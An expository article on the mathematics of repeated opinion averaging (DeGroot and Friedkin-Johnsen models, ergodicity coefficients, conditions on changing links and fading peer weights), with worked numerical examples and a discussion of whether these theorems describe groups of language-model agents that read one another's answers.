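# Consensus theorems for agents with changing averaging weights, and whether they apply to groups of AI agents

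## Repeated averaging among people and AI agents

Consensus theorems concern groups whose members repeatedly revise their opinions after seeing one another's. Each theorem states conditions on who sees whose opinion and how much weight it carries. If the conditions hold, all the opinions approach a single value. The mathematics grew out of social psychology and statistics between the 1950s and the 1970s, and engineers later used it to make mobile robots move together and to combine measurements from sensors. Developers now run groups of language models that read one another's answers and then answer again, and researchers have started to ask whether the theorems cover these groups. Here, "agent" means any member of such a group, human or machine.

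### DeGroot's rule

The standard model comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who in 1974 considered a panel of experts with different probability distributions for the same uncertain quantity. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) describes his procedure, in which each expert replaces their own distribution with a weighted average of everyone's. Since all the opinions have changed, the experts have the same reason to average again, so they repeat the step. The psychologist John French had proposed a simpler version in 1956, in which each person takes the plain mean of the opinions they can see. Proskurnikov and Tempo explain in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) that French was less interested in agreement than in measuring one person's power to steer a group.

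For opinions that are single numbers, DeGroot's rule is

x(t+1) = W x(t)

Here x(t) lists the agents' opinions in round t, and W is the weight matrix, with one row for each agent. The entry w_ij is the share of agent i's next opinion that comes from agent j's current one. No entry is negative and each row sums to one, which makes W row-stochastic.

Suppose two agents, A and B, each have an opinion about some claim, expressed as a probability. A starts at 0.2 and B at 0.8. In each round, A averages the two opinions with 80 percent of the weight on its own and 20 percent on B's, while B puts 60 percent on its own and 40 percent on A's.

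| Round | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.560 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.464 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.387 | 0.426 | 0.038 |

Both are heading for 0.4. That is closer to where A began, because B gives A twice the weight that A gives B.

A's self-weight, the weight it gives its own current opinion, is 0.8, and its peer weight, the total weight it gives others' opinions, is 0.2. When all agents have the same peer weight in round t, λ_t denotes that weight. A link runs from B to A whenever A gives B's opinion positive weight. The spread, D(t), is the largest opinion minus the smallest, which for two agents is the gap in the last column. The range of opinions is the interval from the lowest to the highest. If each opinion is a list of numbers, the range is instead the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the opinions.

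A weighted average always lies within the range of the values being averaged, so under DeGroot's rule the highest opinion never rises and the lowest never falls. The spread between them therefore never grows, but it may not shrink to zero, and most of the theory is about the further conditions needed for that. The problem is harder, but more realistic, when the weights change from round to round, so that x(t+1) = W(t) x(t).

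### Settling, agreeing and being right

It is easy to say that a group "converges" and leave unclear what has happened. At least four different questions hide in that word.

Repeated averaging does not always make opinions settle. If A and B each adopt the other's opinion at every step, they will swap 0.2 and 0.8 forever, even though each step is a valid weighted average that puts all the weight on the other's opinion.

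Repeated averaging can settle without producing agreement. *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (Noorazar, Vixie and colleagues, 2019) uses "convergence" for reaching any resting state and "consensus" for a resting state in which everybody holds the same opinion. Proskurnikov and Tempo give a three-agent example of convergence without consensus. Two agents hold different opinions and never change them, while the third repeatedly averages all three opinions with equal weight. The third agent's opinion settles halfway between the other two, so the group is left with three opinions. Real groups often stay divided, which puzzled the psychologist Robert Abelson because the averaging models he studied typically produced unanimity. He asked "what on earth one must assume" to get two lasting camps, in a passage that Proskurnikov and Tempo quote in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic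 Social Networks. Part II* (2018).

With constant weights that produce consensus, the final opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions. W determines each starting opinion's share of that average, which French called social power. In the example above, A's starting opinion counts for two thirds and B's for one third. In one of French's examples, three people stand in a line, and each averages equally over themselves and their neighbours. The middle person's starting opinion counts for 3/7 of the final opinion, and the outer two count for 2/7 each.

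The theorems don't show whether the common value is true, because nothing in W refers to the facts. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of ten identical language models. Agreement within teams rose as high as 90.1 percent, while accuracy fell below that of simpler methods. Below, "consensus" and "agreement" mean only that all opinions approach one common value, whether or not that value is correct.

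### Growing self-weight and a lasting first opinion

Agents can be stubborn in more than one way, and the theorems treat the cases very differently. An agent may give more and more weight to its current opinion as the rounds go by. Or it may keep returning to its first opinion, as in the rule that Noah Friedkin, a sociologist, and Eugene Johnsen, a mathematician, introduced in 1990:

x_i(t+1) = (1 − a_i) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + a_i x_i(0)

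The number a_i is the agent's initial-opinion anchor, a constant weight on where it started. Setting every a_i to zero gives DeGroot's rule back.

Start A and B at 0.2 and 0.8 again, this time with equal peer weights. In each round A moves a share λ_t of the way toward B, and B moves the same share toward A, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2λ_t. Let the peer weight fade: 1/4 in the first round, then 1/6, 1/8, 1/10 and so on. The gap gets multiplied by 1/2, then 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. Those fractions cancel when multiplied together, and after T rounds the gap is 0.6/(T+1). It is 0.06 after nine rounds and 0.006 after ninety-nine. By that point each agent's self-weight is above 99 percent, so the two are practically ignoring each other, and the gap is still on its way to zero. (A peer weight that fades much faster can leave a gap for good.)

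If the peer weight in W is held at 1/4 and both agents have an anchor of 0.2, A's next opinion is 60 percent its current opinion, 20 percent B's and 20 percent its own first opinion. Each new gap between the agents' opinions is 0.4 times the old gap plus 0.12, so the gap shrinks toward 0.2, with A approaching 0.4 and B approaching 0.6. They never agree, even though each keeps giving the other's opinion 20 percent of the weight.

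A's current opinion already includes everything A has taken from B, so holding on to it preserves the progress made toward agreement, whereas holding on to an anchor brings back some of the original disagreement in every round. A and B move less and less in both cases, so someone who saw only their shrinking movements could not tell which was happening.

Proskurnikov and Tempo show the same contrast with four agents who start at −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1. The agent at 0.6 never changes its opinion. The others all converge to 0.6 without anchors, but if each is anchored to its first opinion with a weight equal to its self-weight, they move toward 0.6 and settle at visibly different values. The tutorial also allows an anchor other than the agent's first opinion, such as a value supplied by the media. For language models, training could plausibly supply such a value.

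### One round of exchange among language models

In the usual format for a group of language-model agents, each agent answers a question, then gets a new prompt containing its own previous answer and its peers' answers, and answers again. Bertalanič and Fortuna used ten agents and three rounds. In the second and third rounds, each agent read up to nine peers' final answers, stated confidence, and shortened reasoning. In other runs each agent saw only two or four peers, which corresponds to removing links in the theorems.

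All ten agents were copies of one model. Their first answers differed only because the software picks each word partly at random, so without that randomness they would have agreed from the start.

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) uses a setup closer to DeGroot's model. Twenty agents discussed topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, each seeing only its neighbours on a network. In most experiments the prompts specified the weights. "Self-confident" agents were told to put 80 percent on their own previous view and "open-minded" agents 60 percent, with the rest divided equally among their neighbours.

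Telling a model to give its own view 80 percent of the weight does not ensure that it will, because nothing in the procedure computes an average. The model takes in text and produces text, and its update rule is whatever function maps an agent's current opinion and its peers' messages to its next opinion. Measurements are needed to determine whether that rule resembles a row of W.

The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay fixed across the rounds, so the agent does not learn in the usual sense. Only the text in its prompt changes. If an agent gives its peers less weight in round 8 than in round 2, the cause must be either what it read and wrote in between or chance.

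### Reading an opinion as a number

Because the theorems are about numbers and language models produce sentences, every test of the theorems needs a way to convert between them. Researchers have used three methods, each of which introduces a different distortion.

The most precise method reads the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words or digits. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, asks for a two-digit degree of belief in a claim and computes the average over all hundred possible answers:

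x = (1/99) Σ (10d₁ + d₂) · p(d₁) · p(d₂ | d₁)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two digits. If the probabilities split evenly between 70 and 80, the reading is 75/99, or about 0.76, whichever number the model would have printed. Repeated readings of the same text agree to within 0.005. The drawback is access: companies often do not release these probabilities in full for their largest models, and Dhayalkar's eight models have at most 9 billion parameters.

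A repeatable measurement can still depend on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held answers constant and changed only the text before them. The average probability of the answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 with the prompt that had originally produced them. Kim and Kang measured the probability of an answer's own words, which is not quite Dhayalkar's quantity, but the same caution applies. In a group discussion, the preceding text changes every round, so it may account for some of an apparent change of opinion.

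Asking the model to state its confidence works with any model, including closed ones, but gives a much coarser measure. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, among them GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale from 0 to 100. The three most frequent values made up between 78.2 and 92.1 percent of each model's responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 in 68.4 percent of cases. A small move toward a peer will therefore often not show up, and two agents can both report 95 while their underlying probabilities differ. Using the digit probabilities, where they are available, largely removes this clumping. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), it cut the share of responses on the five most common values from 92 percent to 1 percent.

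When agents argue in free text without giving a number, a second model can score what they wrote. Yazici and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate each message from −3 (against) to 3 (for), then rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. One point on the original scale then equals about 0.17, so a one-point inconsistency in scoring can create a sizeable gap between two agents who wrote much the same thing.

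Scoring models can give different results when they judge the same item again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had models judge which of two chatbot conversations was better, three times with identical settings. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3 percent of cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), three scorings of the same item matched 68.6 percent of the time, and the largest disagreement was 25 points. The amount of variation depends on the task. In *ListQA* (2026), where the judge marked lists of facts, 86 to 90 percent of items got the same score in all five runs. Yazici and colleagues averaged each agent's scores over the last ten rounds, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct a scorer's consistent bias.

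Coarse stated confidence can therefore hide real disagreement, and a noisy scorer can create apparent disagreement. The spread is especially sensitive to this noise because it depends only on the two most extreme readings, and in a group of twenty at least one reading will usually be off.

Models change their answers when asked again, even if no peer has said anything. In all three methods, this drift looks like persuasion unless the experiment also measures how answers change without peer influence. Dhayalkar therefore took 315 readings per model with no peer message, and Bertalanič and Fortuna ran agents that revised their answers alone.

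### What a sufficient condition can settle

For constant weights, the exact condition for consensus is known. DeGroot's condition is that, after some number of rounds, at least one agent's starting opinion contributes to every agent's current opinion, including its own. In terms of the matrix, some power of W has a column with no zeros. Noorazar and colleagues state that a group reaches consensus from every set of starting opinions if and only if it meets this condition.

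There is no such test for changing weights. Proskurnikov and Tempo wrote in 2018 that researchers had found only sufficient conditions for opinions to converge. In *Recurrent Averaging Inequalities in Multi-Agent Control and Social Dynamics Modeling* (2019), Proskurnikov, Calafiore and Cao described the gap between necessary and sufficient conditions for consensus as still open. A sufficient condition guarantees agreement when it holds, but the group may still agree when it does not.

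A and B can do this in one step. In the first round, each takes half of its next opinion from the other, so both reach 0.5, and they never communicate again. Their peer weight is zero from then on, which violates any condition that requires continuing influence, yet they agree. Proskurnikov and colleagues regard such cases as degenerate and note that theorists usually exclude them by requiring consensus from every possible starting round. A and B fail that stricter requirement, because if they disagreed at the start of round two, they would disagree forever. But the requirement is irrelevant to someone who only wants to know whether this group will agree this time.

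Dhayalkar found that language models sometimes move away from a peer's opinion, which no weight matrix can reproduce. The theorems therefore don't cover those models, but many of his simulated populations still reached agreement. Agreement also doesn't show that the models are averaging. Ten copies of a model that ignored every message and drifted to 0.7 would agree completely without influencing one another.

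## Why averaging produces agreement when peers keep a minimum weight

Most proofs of agreement rely on the weight that agents give to the same peers. If A and B both give C's opinion 30 percent of the weight, C contributes the same amount to each of their next opinions, so only the other 70 percent can make those opinions differ. When every pair of agents shares some weight in this way, the spread of opinions must shrink, and more shared weight guarantees a faster minimum rate.

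### The overlap between two rows

The overlap between agents i and j is the weight that their rows of W have in common:

overlap(i, j) = Σ_k min(w_ik, w_jk)

It is 1 if the two agents use identical weights and 0 if they have no source in common. An agent's own opinion counts as a source, so two agents who each listen to themselves and to the other do overlap. The pair with the smallest overlap sets the bound for the whole group:

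τ(W) = 1 − min over i, j of overlap(i, j)

One round of averaging multiplies the spread by at most τ(W), so D(t+1) ≤ τ(W) D(t).

To prove this, let i be the agent with the highest opinion after the round and j the agent with the lowest, and call their overlap o. We split each agent's weights into the common part, min(w_ik, w_jk), and the remainder. The common part adds the same amount to both new opinions, so it cancels when we subtract them. The remaining weights are never negative and add up to 1 − o for each agent. So i's remainder contributes at most 1 − o times the highest current opinion, and j's contributes at least 1 − o times the lowest. The new spread is therefore at most (1 − o) D(t). Since o is at least the smallest overlap in the group, 1 − o is at most τ(W), so the new spread is at most τ(W) D(t).

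Here is a group of three:

| Agent | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 | Opinion before | Opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 |

Agents 1 and 3 have the common part (0.1, 0.3, 0.1), which sums to 0.5. Agent 2 has an overlap of 0.6 with each of the others, so the smallest overlap is 0.5 and τ(W) is 0.5. The common part contributes 0.25 to both agent 1 and agent 3. Agent 1 puts its remaining half on the opinion 0 and ends at 0.25, while agent 3 puts its remaining half on the opinion 1 and ends at 0.75. The spread falls from 1 to 0.5, exactly the reduction the bound guarantees. It halves in every later round and is below 0.001 after ten rounds.

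The spread can shrink more from other starting opinions. From 0, 1 and 0, the same weights give 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, a spread of 0.3. But no factor smaller than τ(W) bounds the shrinkage for all starting opinions. Suppose i and j are the pair with the smallest overlap, every agent that i weights more heavily than j does starts at 1, and everyone else starts at 0. The gap between i and j after one round is then exactly τ(W).

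The mathematician Roland Dobrushin and the statistician John Hajnal developed this measure in the 1950s for Markov chains, which describe random movement between states. *Heterophilious dynamics enhances consensus* (2013) traces the inequality to Dobrushin and proves it the same way, by subtracting the common part. The measure is usually called the coefficient of ergodicity, and many authors write it in another form. Ofir, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Seminorms and their Applications*, define it as half the largest total difference between two rows. For agents 1 and 3 above, the differences are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and half their sum is again 0.5. The two definitions always agree because the difference between two numbers equals their sum minus twice the smaller one.

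### When the weights change

Nothing in the proof depends on what the weights were in the previous round. If the matrix changes, the inequality applies to each new matrix in turn:

D(T) ≤ τ(W(T−1)) · … · τ(W(1)) · τ(W(0)) · D(0)

For example, if every τ is at most 0.9, the spread after fifty rounds is at most about half a percent of the original, however the weights change from round to round.

But τ is often exactly 1. Suppose four agents are in a line and each averages equally over itself and its neighbours. The two end agents have no source in common, so τ is 1. If the opinions along the line start at 0, 0, 1 and 1, then after one round they are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The middle agents have moved closer together, but the spread is still 1. After a second round the ends are at 1/6 and 5/6, so the spread is 2/3. This matches τ for the two rounds together, which is also 2/3 because the rows for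 the end agents in the squared matrix overlap by 1/3.

Ofir and Morse (2026), in *On Determining the Convergence Rate of an Infinite Product of Stochastic Matrices*, consider all matrices in which every agent has some self-weight and at least one agent can influence everybody, directly or through others. They show that for three or more agents, no single measure of disagreement that multiplies across rounds as τ does can shrink under every one of these matrices, so in general a proof has to cover several rounds at once. However, if the columns of each matrix also add up to one, so that each agent gives out as much influence as it takes in, a measure based on squared differences falls every round, provided the links keep the group connected.

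### A theorem for changing links

Suppose a group of n agents meets these conditions, for some fixed number δ above zero and some whole number B:

- Every agent's self-weight is at least δ in every round.
- Every active link has a weight of at least δ.
- The links are repeatedly connected: taken together over each block of B rounds, they let influence pass from every agent to every other.

Then the opinions approach a single value. Every n − 1 blocks multiply the spread by at most

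c = 1 − n δ^((n−1)B)

and since c is below one, the spread shrinks exponentially. The result goes back to work by the engineer John Tsitsiklis and colleagues in the 1980s, and Blondel, Hendrickx and colleagues (2005), in *Convergence in Multiagent Coordination, Consensus, and Flocking*, give a closely related version with an outline of the proof.

The proof tracks how one agent's starting opinion spreads through the group. At first, it contributes only to that agent's own opinion. Once it contributes to another agent's opinion, that agent's self-weight ensures that some of it always remains. Until the starting opinion has reached everyone, the connection condition guarantees that within each block of B rounds, an agent it has reached will influence one it has not. Each block therefore adds at least one agent, so the starting opinion reaches the whole group within n − 1 blocks.

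A starting opinion may be very diluted by the time it has reached everyone, but each of the (n−1)B rounds multiplies its share by at least δ, so it keeps a share of at least δ^((n−1)B) in everyone's opinion. The same holds for all n starting opinions. Every entry in the matrix that describes these rounds together is therefore at least δ^((n−1)B), and any two rows overlap by at least nδ^((n−1)B). The inequality for τ then gives the factor c.

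For two agents who influence each other in every round with weights of at least 1/4, c is 1 − 2/4, or one half, which is exactly the rate in the earlier example with a constant peer weight of 1/4 and no anchor. For larger groups the guarantee quickly becomes very weak. Suppose agents 1 and 2 average in odd rounds and agents 2 and 3 in even rounds, each giving the other 20 percent of the weight. Then n is 3, B is 2 and δ is 0.2, so c is 0.9952 for every four rounds. The theorem guarantees that a spread of 1 will fall below 0.01 after about 3,800 rounds, but agents that start at 0, 0.5 and 1 reach that point in fewer than 40.

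Some of this pessimism is unavoidable. *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Control* shows that when one agent can influence another without being influenced in return, the time to agreement can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the size of the group. More regular groups can agree much faster. For one particular averaging rule over changing links, *Degree Fluctuations and the Convergence Time of Consensus Algorithms* (2011) gives a bound that grows only polynomially in n and B. The theorem is therefore good evidence that a group will eventually agree, but a poor guide to how long it will take.

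The network can change from round to round. In the example with three agents, one sits out each round, so influence cannot pass between all three in any single round. The links can follow a schedule, change at random, or depend on the agents' opinions, as long as every block connects the group and the weights stay above δ.

Proskurnikov and Tempo state a version that doesn't require influence to run in every direction. Each block needs only one agent whose influence can reach everybody else, and it may be a different agent each time. This allows a leader who ignores the group, in which case everybody converges to the leader's opinion. It rules out two such leaders with different opinions, because neither can ever reach the other. The proof for this version needs more blocks, (n−1)² in total. At least one agent must be able to reach everybody in n − 1 of them, because if each of the n agents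 could do so in at most n − 2 blocks, they would cover only n(n − 2) blocks, one fewer than (n−1)². That agent's opinion then reaches the whole group, which multiplies the spread by at most 1 − δ^((n−1)²B).

If any of the conditions fails, the group may not agree. A and B, for example, had no self-weight and kept swapping opinions. If the weights shrink to zero over time, no fixed δ bounds them from below, and whether the group agrees depends on how fast they shrink. Linearity matters less, because the theorem extends to some nonlinear updates. Checking every possible case instead of relying on these conditions can be slow. Suppose we know which weight matrices a group could use but not the order in which it will use them. *How to decide consensus?* (2012) proves that a computer can always determine whether every possible order leads to agreement, but that the problem is NP-hard, so no known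 method is fast in all cases.

### Coming together and settling down

A shrinking spread does not obviously mean that opinions settle, because they might conceivably draw together while the whole group keeps moving up and down forever. Probabilists call a sequence of matrices weakly ergodic if the rows of its running product become more and more alike, and strongly ergodic if the product also converges to a fixed matrix with identical rows.

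Samprit Chatterjee and Eugene Seneta proved in 1977 that, under repeated averaging, the differences between agents vanish for all starting opinions if and only if the agents always converge to a common value. Each round's range of opinions lies inside the previous one, so if the ranges shrink to zero length, they close in on a single point. Proving agreement therefore only requires showing that the spread vanishes.

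This depends on the order of multiplication. In averaging, each new matrix goes on the left of the product. In a Markov chain it goes on the right, and the starting point can stop mattering even though the position never settles. For example, if an object jumps to place 1 on every odd step and to place 2 on every even step, its starting point stops mattering after one step, but its position keeps alternating. When the same matrices are used as averaging weights, everyone copies agent 1 in the first round. Everyone then copies agent 2 in the second round, but agent 2 already holds agent 1's opinion, so nothing changes.

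*G Method and Finite-Time Consensus* (Păun, 2025) gives a less obvious example of permanent agreement. Four agents start at 2, 4, 1 and 1 and use different weights in each round. By the third round, all four are at 338/256, or about 1.32, although none of the three weight matrices has identical rows. They will stay there whatever weights they use afterwards.

A guarantee that the group will agree doesn't determine the value it agrees on. *Decentralized Optimization over Time-Varying Row-Stochastic Digraphs* (2025) notes that when weights change, each starting opinion's share of the final value depends on the entire sequence of weight matrices and generally has no explicit formula.

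### Links that return too rarely

The theorem requires a limit on how long the group can go without being connected. Without this limit, the agents can fail to agree even if every link keeps returning, so that influence passes from everyone to everyone infinitely often. Blondel and colleagues describe a three-agent example of this failure, originally a textbook exercise.

For example, three agents start at 0, 0 and 1. In each round, only one agent listens, and only to one other. It gives half the weight to its own opinion and half to the other's, so all positive weights are at least 1/2. Agent 1 listens to agent 3 for two rounds, then agent 3 listens to agent 2 for three rounds, then agent 2 listens to agent 1 for four rounds. The cycle continues in the same order, with each stretch one round longer than the one before.

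| Stretch | Rounds | Who listens | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 0.750 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 to 2 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 to 1 | 0.750 | 0.703 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 to 3 | 0.145 | 0.703 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 to 2 | 0.145 | 0.703 | 0.694 | 0.559 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 to 1 | 0.145 | 0.149 | 0.694 | 0.550 |

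The spread keeps falling but never gets below 0.54. In each stretch, one agent leaves the agent it nearly agrees with and moves almost all the way to the opposite side. The spread shrinks only because the agent stops slightly short. A stretch of s rounds leaves 1/2^s of the gap between listener and speaker, so the total loss of spread is at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2. The spread starts at 1, so it cannot reach 0. The individual opinions don't settle either, because every agent keeps moving between about 0.15 and about 0.69.

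All the conditions of the theorem hold except the fixed B. After its first stretch of listening, agent 1 waits 7 rounds before it hears from agent 3 again, then 13, then 19. If every stretch lasted two rounds, each link would return within a fixed time and the group would agree.

The long gaps prevent agreement because they give one agent time to adopt another's opinion almost completely without influencing that agent in return. If all three agents kept their opinions during the gaps, those rounds would change nothing, and we could delete them from the sequence.

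### Why reciprocal links repair it

If influence runs both ways, then whenever one agent listens to another, the other listens back, and each again gives the other half the weight. In the first round, agents 1 and 3 both move to 0.5, and the rest of their stretch changes nothing. Agents 3 and 2 then both move to 0.25, and agents 2 and 1 to 0.375. The spread falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and it keeps halving with every stretch, however long the stretches become.

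Blondel and colleagues prove that opinions converge to a common value if the weights agents give themselves and the peers they are listening to stay above a minimum δ, links are reciprocal, and the group never permanently splits into parts that don't communicate with each other. This holds no matter how long the gaps between communications are.

We can rescale the opinions so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0. The agent at 1 keeps the same opinion until it communicates with another agent. When it does, both agents give its opinion a weight of at least δ, so at least two agents now have opinions of δ or more. Until someone in this group communicates with an agent outside it, its members average only among themselves, so none of them can fall below the group's lowest opinion. At the next contact with an outsider, at least one more agent joins, and everyone in the enlarged group is at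 δ² or above. After at most n − 1 such contacts, every agent is at δ^(n−1) or above and none has risen above 1, so the spread is at most 1 − δ^(n−1) times its original size.

Reciprocity matters while the group is waiting for its next contact. If links were one-way, a member could listen to an outsider during that wait, without influencing anyone outside the group, and lose nearly all of its value. This happens to agent 3 in the second stretch of the counterexample, where its value drops from 1 to 0.125 while agent 2's stays at 0.

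Because the argument counts contacts rather than rounds, it sets no limit on how many rounds agreement takes. If contacts become increasingly rare, agreement can take arbitrarily long. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that with reciprocal links and the same minimum weights, every opinion settles even if the group splits, and any two agents joined by a chain of links that keep recurring end up with the same opinion.

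Blondel and colleagues allow an agent to reply within a fixed number of rounds rather than simultaneously, and to use opinions that are a few rounds out of date. But they also show that if messages grow older without limit, agents may never agree, even with reciprocity. Suppose two agents start at 0 and 1, and the rounds are grouped into stretches. In each round, each agent averages its current opinion with the opinion the other held at the start of the stretch. After a long stretch, they have almost exchanged opinions. If the stretches last two rounds, then three, then four and so on, the gap between the agents' opinions shrinks toward about 0.29 instead of zero.

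Influence does not have to be equal in both directions, either. *Convergence of type-symmetric and cut-balanced consensus seeking systems (extended version)* (2011) applies its condition to groups instead of pairs, requiring any group that influences outsiders to also receive influence from them. So three agents can pass influence around in a circle, as long as all the links in the circle are active together.

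Bolouki and Malhamé (2012), in *Criteria for Unconditional Convergence to Single or Multiple Consensuses*, use a related condition they call balanced asymmetry. It implies, among other things, that the total weight any group gives to outsiders is at most a fixed multiple of the weight outsiders give to it. Under this condition, there is an exact test for whether the agents will agree from every starting round, even if their weights change. The test uses a property that *On Backward Product of Stochastic Matrices* (Touri and Nedić, 2011) had shown to be necessary for agreement in any group. The property concerns a set of agents chosen in each round, whose members may change between rounds but whose size stays the same. For every such choice, the weight flowing between the chosen set and the rest, added up over all rounds, must be infinite.

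Because the set's members can change, the test detects that A and B never agree when they swap opinions forever. If the set contains A in even rounds and B in odd rounds, it follows one opinion back and forth, and no weight ever crosses its boundary. The three agents with growing gaps pass the test and still disagree, because their one-way links violate balanced asymmetry. For groups that satisfy balanced asymmetry, agreement depends on the total weight exchanged over time, and no single exchange has to stay above a minimum.

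## How fast agents may turn away from their peers and still agree

People often become harder to persuade as a discussion goes on. They can still agree, as in the earlier example with weights of 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on. The theorem for changing links does not cover such cases, but for one simple model, economists worked out exactly how fast the weights may fall while still allowing agreement.

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, study people who hear the same information many times over and fail to allow for the repetition. Someone without this bias would discount a friend's view that merely echoes their own from last week, whereas people who have it go on averaging. Kivinen and Tumennasan (2019), in *Consensus in Social Networks*, write the rule as a blend of staying put and averaging. In matrix form it is

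W(t) = (1 − λ_t) I + λ_t T

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every opinion unchanged, and T is a fixed weight matrix that determines who listens to whom and in what proportions. The number λ_t, between 0 and 1, determines how far each agent moves toward the average given by T. If T gives an agent some weight on itself, the agent's peer weight is a fixed fraction of λ_t, so it shrinks in proportion as λ_t does.

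### Two agents who move toward their midpoint

Suppose A starts at 0.2 and B at 0.8, and T sends both to their midpoint. In round t each moves a share λ_t of the way there, which multiplies the gap by 1 − λ_t. Number the rounds from 1 and compare two ways of fading:

| Rounds completed | Gap if λ_t = 1/(t+1) | Gap if λ_t = 1/(t+1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
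| 9 | 0.060 | 0.330 |
| 99 | 0.006 | 0.303 |
| 999 | 0.0006 | 0.3003 |

The middle column is the earlier example in different notation, since moving halfway to the midpoint is the same as moving a quarter of the way to the other agent. In the last column, the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. Their product after t rounds is (t+2)/(2(t+1)), which approaches one half. A and B therefore end up at 0.35 and 0.65, with half of their original disagreement permanently unresolved.

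Both sequences of weights go to zero, but 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... adds up to about 0.645. An infinite total closes the gap because 1 − λ is never more than e^(−λ), so the gap after t rounds is at most its original size times e^(−(λ_1 + λ_2 + ... + λ_t)). If the total is finite, the remaining weights add up to less than one from some round on. The product of the remaining factors 1 − λ is at least one minus that sum, so part of any gap left at that point remains permanently.

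### The proof by coin flips

The same condition holds for larger groups if T is connected and aperiodic and every λ_t stays below some fixed bound less than one. Connected means that influence can pass from every agent to every other, and aperiodicity rules out endless cycles such as swapping. Under these assumptions, the group agrees from every starting round, whatever its opinions, if and only if the λ_t add up to infinity. Uribe and Jadbabaie (2018), in *On Increasing Self-Confidence in Non-Bayesian Social Learning over Time-Varying Directed Graphs*, credit DeMarzo and colleagues with the idea of using coin flips for such proofs.

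Imagine replacing the partial step in round t with a gamble. A coin lands heads with probability λ_t. On heads, the whole group applies T in full, and on tails nobody moves. The average result of this gamble is (1 − λ_t) I + λ_t T, which is exactly W(t). Because the tosses are independent, the average of the product over many rounds equals the product of the averages. And because T is the only matrix that ever acts on the opinions, the random product is just a power of T:

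W(t) · … · W(2) · W(1) = E[T^N] = Σ_k P(N = k) T^k

where N is the number of heads in the first t rounds and E stands for the expected value. With weights of 1/2 and then 1/3, for example, the chance of no heads is 1/3, of one head 1/2 and of two heads 1/6. Two rounds of partial averaging therefore have the same effect as the mixture (1/3) I + (1/2) T + (1/6) T². We could get this by multiplying out the brackets, but the coins make it obvious what happens in the long run.

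Suppose the λ_t add up to infinity. The chance that no more heads come up after round s is the product of all later factors 1 − λ_t, which is zero by the same bound as for two agents. So heads come up infinitely often, and N grows without limit. Since T is connected and aperiodic, some power of it has no zero entries, so its high powers approach a matrix with identical rows. T^N therefore approaches this matrix too, and so does its expected value, because the entries always lie between 0 and 1. Since the rows of this matrix are identical, all agents approach the same opinion.

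Now suppose the sum is finite, and start the process late enough that the remaining λ_t add up to less than one half. The chance of never getting heads is then above one half, so every agent keeps more than half the weight on the opinion it held at that start. If one agent starts at 0 and another at 1, the first stays below one half and the second stays above it.

This argument starts from a late round, and a group can occasionally agree before then. Suppose T gives each of two agents a weight of 0.1 on itself and 0.9 on the other. If λ_1 = 5/9, both agents move to the midpoint in the first round, and they stay there even if every later λ_t is zero. They therefore agree even though the λ_t have a finite sum. This cannot happen if every λ_t is below one half, because the opinions after each round then determine the opinions before it. Any late disagreement then comes from some set of opinions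 in round 1, so the condition is exact for that starting round too.

Another way to introduce chance is to have each agent separately adopt one opinion at random, with its averaging weights as the probabilities. *A Random Adaptation Perspective on Distributed Averaging* (2022) shows that, for any sequence of weight matrices, averaging produces agreement from every starting round if and only if such a random process is certain to reach complete agreement in finite time.

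### Fading changes the speed and not the destination

The coin argument also shows that the group agrees on the same value for every sequence of λ_t with an infinite sum, because the identical rows that T^N approaches depend only on T. In the first example, A keeps 80 percent and B keeps 60 percent. Two thirds of A's opinion plus one third of B's equals 0.4 at the start, and this sum stays the same whether the agents apply T, do nothing, or use any blend of the two. A and B therefore agree on 0.4 whether λ_t is 1 in every round or falls like 1/t.

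*Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Uni-Dimensional Opinions* (Zwiebel, Vayanos and DeMarzo, 2001), an earlier version of the economists' article, links each agent's share of the final belief (French's social power) to its position in the network. The share does not also depend on how quickly the agents harden, because they all have the same λ_t. If instead A stopped listening at once and B continued, B would end up at A's 0.2.

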